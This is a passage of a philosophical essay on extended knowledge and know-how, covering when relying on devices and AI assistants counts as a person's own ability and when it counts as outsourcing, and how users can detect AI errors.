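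Cañas holds that being disposed to notice errors is not enough. Someone who has reason to doubt a belief must actually detect the error and revise the belief. To do so, he argues, she has to distinguish the process that leads to knowledge from its rivals. Palermos requires the process to interact continuously with the rest of her thinking, but rival processes can all meet this criterion. Galileo, for example, observed sunspots and the phases of Venus through his own telescope. His former student Benedetto Castelli had predicted the phases from Copernicus's model, while the Jesuit Christoph Scheiner relied on his own and his colleagues' observations and on the authority of other scholars. All three methods were well integrated, so we cannot tell from integration which of them deserves the credit.

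Cañas sees no neutral way to decide between Galileo's standards and those of the Jesuits. Letting the right process depend on its users' purposes doesn't settle the dispute, because Galileo wanted to establish himself as an authority at court and the Jesuits their college. If responsible belief requires a neutral decision, nobody in such a dispute has knowledge. Cañas prefers to drop the requirement and accept that people always judge methods from within a practice. He denies that this makes all methods equally good, since that would follow only if we could compare them from a standpoint outside every practice.

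On Andrada's account, Otto's social setting changes what he has to do to meet the standard but not the standard itself, so the account isn't already relativist, though it may look that way. We can test whether Otto meets the standard by seeing whether his reminders get him to the museum on the right day. Cañas himself accepts that an opponent of relativism can allow standards of ability to vary with context.

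Cañas's demand for discrimination between methods also seems too strong. If Otto doubts an entry, he can act responsibly by asking Greg or suspending judgement, without first working out which of all the available methods leads to knowledge. Cañas grants that his argument would extend to many theories of purely inner knowledge, so it gives no special reason to distrust devices. The argument is more troubling where communities disagree about what counts as a reliable source, since Andrada's third step is to consider people's practices, but it includes no way to choose between conflicting ones.

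## Telling an extended ability from a task handed to a machine

Most work on extended knowledge is about knowing facts, such as the museum's address. But people also use devices to do things, like find a route, translate a letter or match colours. Someone who gets good results this way may have gained a new ability, or she may only have handed the task to a machine. Handing a mental task to something that doesn't become part of one's own ability is called cognitive outsourcing.

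### Know-how as ability

Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle, for example, knows that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride. Gilbert Ryle attacked this idea in the 1940s. He held that knowing how and knowing that are distinct kinds of knowledge, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* calls anti-intellectualism. Most anti-intellectualists think a person knows how to do something because she has a suitable ability. She may also need some beliefs, since nobody knows how to fly a plane to Paris without believing that planes fly, but her know-how does not consist in those beliefs.

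Being able to do something isn't always enough for knowing how to do it. Carter and Andrada borrow a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which Susie likes to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking annoys him. In fact, he is annoyed by the way she taps her cigarette box whenever she smokes. Susie can reliably annoy Joe, but she doesn't know how to annoy him.

In *Extended Knowledge-How*, Carter and Czarnecki argue that anti-intellectualism avoids a standard objection to extended belief. The objection is that if Otto believes what is in his notebook, it is hard to explain why someone who consults a phone book doesn't believe every number in it. But if know-how consists in ability, as anti-intellectualists hold, it could extend beyond the body even if beliefs never do. They propose another parity principle: if a person has an ability that would amount to know-how if its basis were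 biological, then she has the know-how, whatever the basis is.

They apply it to two cases. Inga knows how to withdraw money from a cash machine, which involves recalling her PIN. Otto is just like her except that his PIN is in the notebook, so he knows how to use the machine too. Jens has a red-green colour deficiency and paints landscapes with glasses whose software identifies the colours he can't tell apart. He has the same know-how as Anna, who paints with ordinary vision. Jens could still paint without the glasses, though not as well, whereas Otto could not use the machine at all without his notebook.

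### Why sharing out the work is a poor test

In *Extending knowledge-how*, Andrada (2022) objects that this account fails to separate extended know-how from outsourcing. Suppose, for example, that Pia reads no Japanese but pastes Japanese letters into a translation program and forwards the English versions to her colleagues. If something in her head turned Japanese into English just as reliably, we would probably say that she knew how to translate. The parity principle then seems to imply that she already knows how to translate, though it is more natural to say that the program translates for her.

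Carter and Czarnecki offer a partial answer. They say that if Otto merely obeyed someone's signals, the signaller would not be part of his thinking, at least according to dynamical systems theory, because the influence would run only one way. With the notebook it runs both ways, since Otto writes the entries and the entries guide what he does and writes next. But their principle for know-how doesn't include two-way influence, and adding it might not help, because Pia could exchange fifty messages with a chatbot about a letter and still have no idea whether the translation was right.

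Andrada considers a solution that looks at how the person and the device divide the task. She finds it unsatisfactory, but thinks its failure shows the importance of the person's skilled interaction with the device. Jens relies entirely on his glasses to tell red from green, which is essential to the painting, yet he seems to know how to paint. Someone who assembles a wardrobe while an app dictates every movement does all the lifting and screwing, but she may be helpless as soon as a panel doesn't match the instructions. So neither the amount of work a person does nor its importance gives the right answer in both cases.

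Andrada's own test is whether the hybrid ability formed by the person and device together is self-regulated. She draws on cognitive psychology and on anti-intellectualists such as Ryle, who thought that a skilled person, unlike someone acting from habit, is ready to notice and correct her lapses. Jens could pass this test. He can see that a hillside has come out wrong, suspect that the evening light is making the software inaccurate, and mix the colour again. Pia can't check her translations in a comparable way. She might notice that an English sentence makes no sense, but she would miss a fluent mistranslation.

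The test leaves open what the "self" in "self-regulated" refers to. If it is the whole system of person and device, a program that finds and fixes its own mistakes would make the hybrid ability self-regulated even if the person did nothing, which would be outsourcing. Andrada's emphasis on skilled interaction suggests that the person must do some of the regulating. That reading is more plausible, but then it matters how much the person must do, and modern software does more and more of the regulating.

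Andrada also argues that extended know-how has practical advantages over outsourcing. One likely advantage is that someone who regulates what she does with a device can adapt when the task changes. But outsourcing need not be a failing. Tanesini (2022), in *Scaffolding Knowledge*, argues that human knowledge has often grown because people shifted mental effort onto physical and social structures, and so could "succeed more by contributing less". Pia may be right to let the program translate, as long as she doesn't consider herself a translator or let her colleagues think she is one.

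### Must the ability be the person's own?

Another way to exclude unearned abilities is to require autonomy, as Carter does in his book *Autonomous Knowledge*. He argues that knowledge must come about through the subject and not because an external device compelled it, as Tweedt puts it in a review also titled *Autonomous knowledge*. For know-how, Carter requires the person to have some intellectual grasp of the method by which she succeeds, according to *Skills and savoir-faire*, which criticises this requirement.

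In *Does know-how need to be autonomous?*, Andrada argues that Carter applies the autonomy condition unevenly, imposing it on people whose performance is enhanced by technology but not on everyone else. If it applied to everyone, it might imply that young children don't know how to do things they plainly can do. Carter avoids this by exempting some unenhanced know-how. Andrada prefers to require autonomy of all know-how, and argues that children can meet the requirement. Robertson (2024), in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, also thinks Carter has failed to show how less sophisticated agents could have know-how on his account. Carter responds to Andrada and his other commentators in *Replies to my Critics*, whose abstract on PhilPeople lists know-how and cognitive development among its topics.

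Andrada is right that a condition on know-how shouldn't depend on whether a device is involved. Otherwise we would be holding devices to a higher standard merely because they are devices. But she leaves open how ownership of an ability relates to self-regulation, and someone can regulate an ability without owning it. A woman might wake up with an implant, fitted without her consent, that lets her play the piano. She may regulate her playing by correcting it as she goes, though she did nothing to acquire the ability and has no idea how she does it.

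Carter and Andrada return to parity in their joint paper on intentional action. In one example, Otto drives about 50 hours from New York to Los Angeles and stays on Interstate 70 through Missouri because his notebook lists that route. Someone who drives home without thinking about it still does so intentionally, so if acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing, that knowledge need not always be conscious. Stored knowledge must therefore be enough, and Otto stores his in the notebook.

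Their other example concerns three decorators. Amy chooses colours well by eye. Charles, who is colour-blind, picks at random and gets lucky. Neil, modelled on the artist Neil Harbisson, is also colour-blind, but he has an "Eyeborg", a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds, and he combines colours masterfully. He seems to choose colours as intentionally as Amy does. Carter and Andrada conclude that his skill rests partly on the Eyeborg. They propose that a skill extends to an external part if people characteristically exercise the skill through a process in which that part would count as cognitive by the parity principle.

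A critic could reply that Neil's skill is entirely in his brain and that the Eyeborg is part of his situation, as a racket is part of a tennis player's. Carter and Andrada answer by imagining Neil without the Eyeborg. They say he still has a skill that he can't use for the moment, unlike someone who would be bad with colours even with the device. But this comparison seems to favour the critic, because if neither man has an Eyeborg, the difference between them is presumably in what Neil's brain has learned. Carter and Andrada concede that the critic's story is coherent. Their better argument is that it would be odd to deny that a cochlear implant someone has had since birth is part of her hearing. Their principle for skills also doesn't mention self-regulation. Anyone who accepts Andrada's objection to Carter and Czarnecki will want to add it, because otherwise Pia may count as a skilled translator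 after all.

Andrada and Carter's 2025 article on mind-technology problems sets out general questions to ask about an ability and the technology connected to it. *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities*, a largely sympathetic reply from October 2025, describes these as questions about what the relationship between the two consists in, how we should evaluate it and what it means for knowledge. The reply applies them to technologies meant to improve people morally, and finds that the article also raises the issue of how far such abilities depend on their social and cultural context. The distinction between ability and outsourcing is important here because someone who apologises whenever an app prompts her may behave better without knowing any better how to treat people. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues find that AI can widen what people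 can do as moral agents, but can also undermine their autonomy and reduce their responsibility.

### Seeing through a system and seeing into it

To regulate what she does with a device, a person has to notice when something is going wrong. AI systems can make this hard because they are so easy to use. Andrada, Clowes and Smart explain the difficulty in *Varieties of Transparency* by distinguishing two senses in which technology can be transparent. A system is transparent in use, or phenomenally transparent, when a skilled user sees through it. It is reflectively transparent when people can see into it and so find out how it works and what it does.

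Transparency can concern information about a system, such as its algorithms and training data, or its material side, including the energy and labour that go into it. Andrada and colleagues add transformational transparency, which is about how the system changes its user. Ordinary demands for openness tend to leave this out. For example, constant use of satellite navigation can make someone better or worse at finding her own way, but she has no ready means of finding out. She may notice a loss only when she is without the system.

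A system can therefore be transparent in use and opaque in every other respect. Andrada and colleagues give the example of Facebook's algorithm for selecting posts. People could keep up with their friends without noticing the algorithm, but they could not see why it showed them one post rather than another, and they had little power to change it. Ease of use does not cause the opacity, but it removes occasions on which a user might start to question the system, so the system can bias what she does for a long time without her suspecting it.

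Andrada and colleagues recommend designing systems that users can both see through and see into, to some degree. They link seeing through to the basic capacity to act, and seeing into to a stronger kind of agency that includes reflecting on one's projects and regulating oneself. They don't conclude that systems should always display their workings, because a driver who had to read why Google Maps preferred one road to another would be in danger. But she can use that information when she plans the journey, and may want to change how the system chooses routes. Their advice fits Andrada's test for know-how well, because a user can't correct for a bias she has no way to discover. Information alone won't make her skilled, though, since most people could do little with a list of a neural network's parameters.

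### Relying on AI without taking on its errors

Wheeler is more cautious. Neural networks sometimes make bizarre mistakes, such as failing to recognise an obvious car, and people who use a system without noticing it may adopt its mistakes. He has therefore suggested designing such systems so that users keep noticing them. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, reply that people can use AI both fluently and responsibly, provided they would notice if it stopped working reliably.

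They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind user. An early version doesn't announce closed doors. Amna, who keeps walking into them, learns to rely on what EarSpeak says and to draw no conclusions from its silence. After a while she does this without thinking. Her way of using the device is now reliable even though the device itself still isn't. She can do this because the fault has a pattern. If EarSpeak missed one table in a hundred, she would find it much harder to learn when to distrust it.

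Naeem and Hauser describe two ways to become sensitive to such failures. A user can learn why the system is reliable and when it is likely to fail, though even the engineers of a neural network may not fully know this. Or she can use the system for a long time, until its results are so connected to her other beliefs that a wrong one stands out. Either way, she needs something to compare the results with. A heart surgeon will suspect her AI if it recommends cutting an important vein. Faiza, who asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy, would reject the answer "from sunlight" because she knows the deep sea is dark, but she would probably accept a subtler mistake. Naeem and Hauser recommend that experts be the ones to use expert systems, that systems fail conspicuously instead of offering a best guess, and, in a considerable concession to Wheeler, that a system prone to many subtle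 errors keep drawing attention to itself.

Language models are a difficult case for this approach, as Faiza's example suggests. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe how conversation can encourage unwarranted trust in a system. The chatbots of 2023 said "I", answered follow-up questions and paused as if to think, so users could experience them as a "quasi-other", something less than a person but more than an object. Heersmink and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust chatbots more the more human they seem. Smooth interaction can also increase trust, even though users know little about the data and algorithms behind the answers. When one of the team asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, it answered 1802, about three centuries too late. Models have improved enormously since then, but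 users still need to match their trust to a model's reliability, and they get less practice at spotting errors as errors become rarer.

Heersmink and colleagues also observe that language models shift work from the person to the machine. A word processor helps a person write, whereas a chatbot can produce a whole essay from one instruction. On Andrada's test, someone who knows what she wants to argue, rejects weak drafts and can say what is wrong with them may be exercising an extended ability, even if she types very little. If the test were instead how the work is divided, nearly all writing done with a chatbot in this way would count as outsourcing.

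That assumes her aims stay her own. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces the term "midtention" for cases in which generative AI takes part in forming a person's intentions. Its main examples are drawing and writing, and it discusses risks to authenticity and the danger that creative abilities will atrophy. These cases also complicate self-regulation. A writer corrects a draft by comparing it with what she meant to say. If the system's suggestions have changed what she means to say, she may approve a draft she would have rejected earlier. People also influence one another in this way, and the change may be an improvement.

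Clark is more hopeful. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI. This is a good answer to the objection that relying on AI is unnatural, but it doesn't give us a way to distinguish uses that extend a person's abilities from uses that replace them. New Scientist reports that Clark also worries that people who depend on generative AI and other online services are vulnerable if these become unavailable. This vulnerability isn't a sign of outsourcing, since Otto would be just as vulnerable without his notebook.

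### An assistant that keeps track of commitments

The following case, which is not Andrada's own, applies her ideas to an AI assistant. Marta and Ben each run a small catering firm, and both use the same assistant. It reads their messages, stores what they have promised to whom, and gives them a summary every morning.

Ben follows whatever is in the summary. If two deliveries clash, he asks the assistant what to do and follows its answer. Marta has learned that the assistant tends to treat "let's aim for Friday" as a firm date, so she words her messages differently or corrects the entry. When a Thursday in June looks empty, she is surprised and searches for the missing order. She also tells the assistant which clients will forgive a late delivery.

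Marta and Ben may both keep all their appointments for months, with the assistant doing most of the recording and sorting. But on Andrada's test, only Marta has a good claim to an extended ability to manage her commitments, because she notices when things are going wrong and adjusts what she and the assistant do together. Ben has outsourced the job. He may still know the facts the machine supplies, such as that he has a delivery at three o'clock, much as a traveller can learn the way from a reliable stranger.

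Whether either of them knows depends on whether their use of the assistant meets Andrada's standard of minimal epistemic hygiene. Otto's notebook is a poor guide to what this requires, because its entries are fixed and he wrote them himself. The assistant writes a new summary each day, and it can turn a tentative plan into a promise, merge two orders or leave one out. The company behind it may also update the model overnight, which makes months of good summaries weaker evidence that the next one will be accurate.

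Marta could compare a sample of entries with the original messages, but this would reliably reveal only frequent errors. If one entry in ten were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still have about a 12 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. If one in a hundred were wrong, the chance would be about 82 per cent. She would do better to concentrate on commitments that would have serious consequences if missed, and to check them when she plans her week rather than in the middle of a delivery.

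Marta also can't find what the summary omits by checking its entries. She has to start from messages in which she promised something and see whether each promise appears in the summary. Until she has done so, she should treat the summary as Amna treats EarSpeak, relying on what it includes more than on what it leaves out. The designers can help by linking each entry to its source and by having the assistant report when it can't open her mailbox, instead of producing a shorter list that looks complete. Her clients can also help by confirming their orders.

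On Andrada's view of know-how, this checking is part of Marta's ability, provided that she does it well and doesn't end up redoing the assistant's work. She also has an advantage over Faiza, because she made most of the promises herself and can often tell when one is missing. She could lose that advantage if she stops paying attention to what she promises or lets the assistant accept orders on her behalf. This would be a hidden change of the kind that Andrada and colleagues describe, and inspecting the assistant would not reveal it. Marta could check for it by occasionally writing down the week's commitments from memory before she opens the summary.
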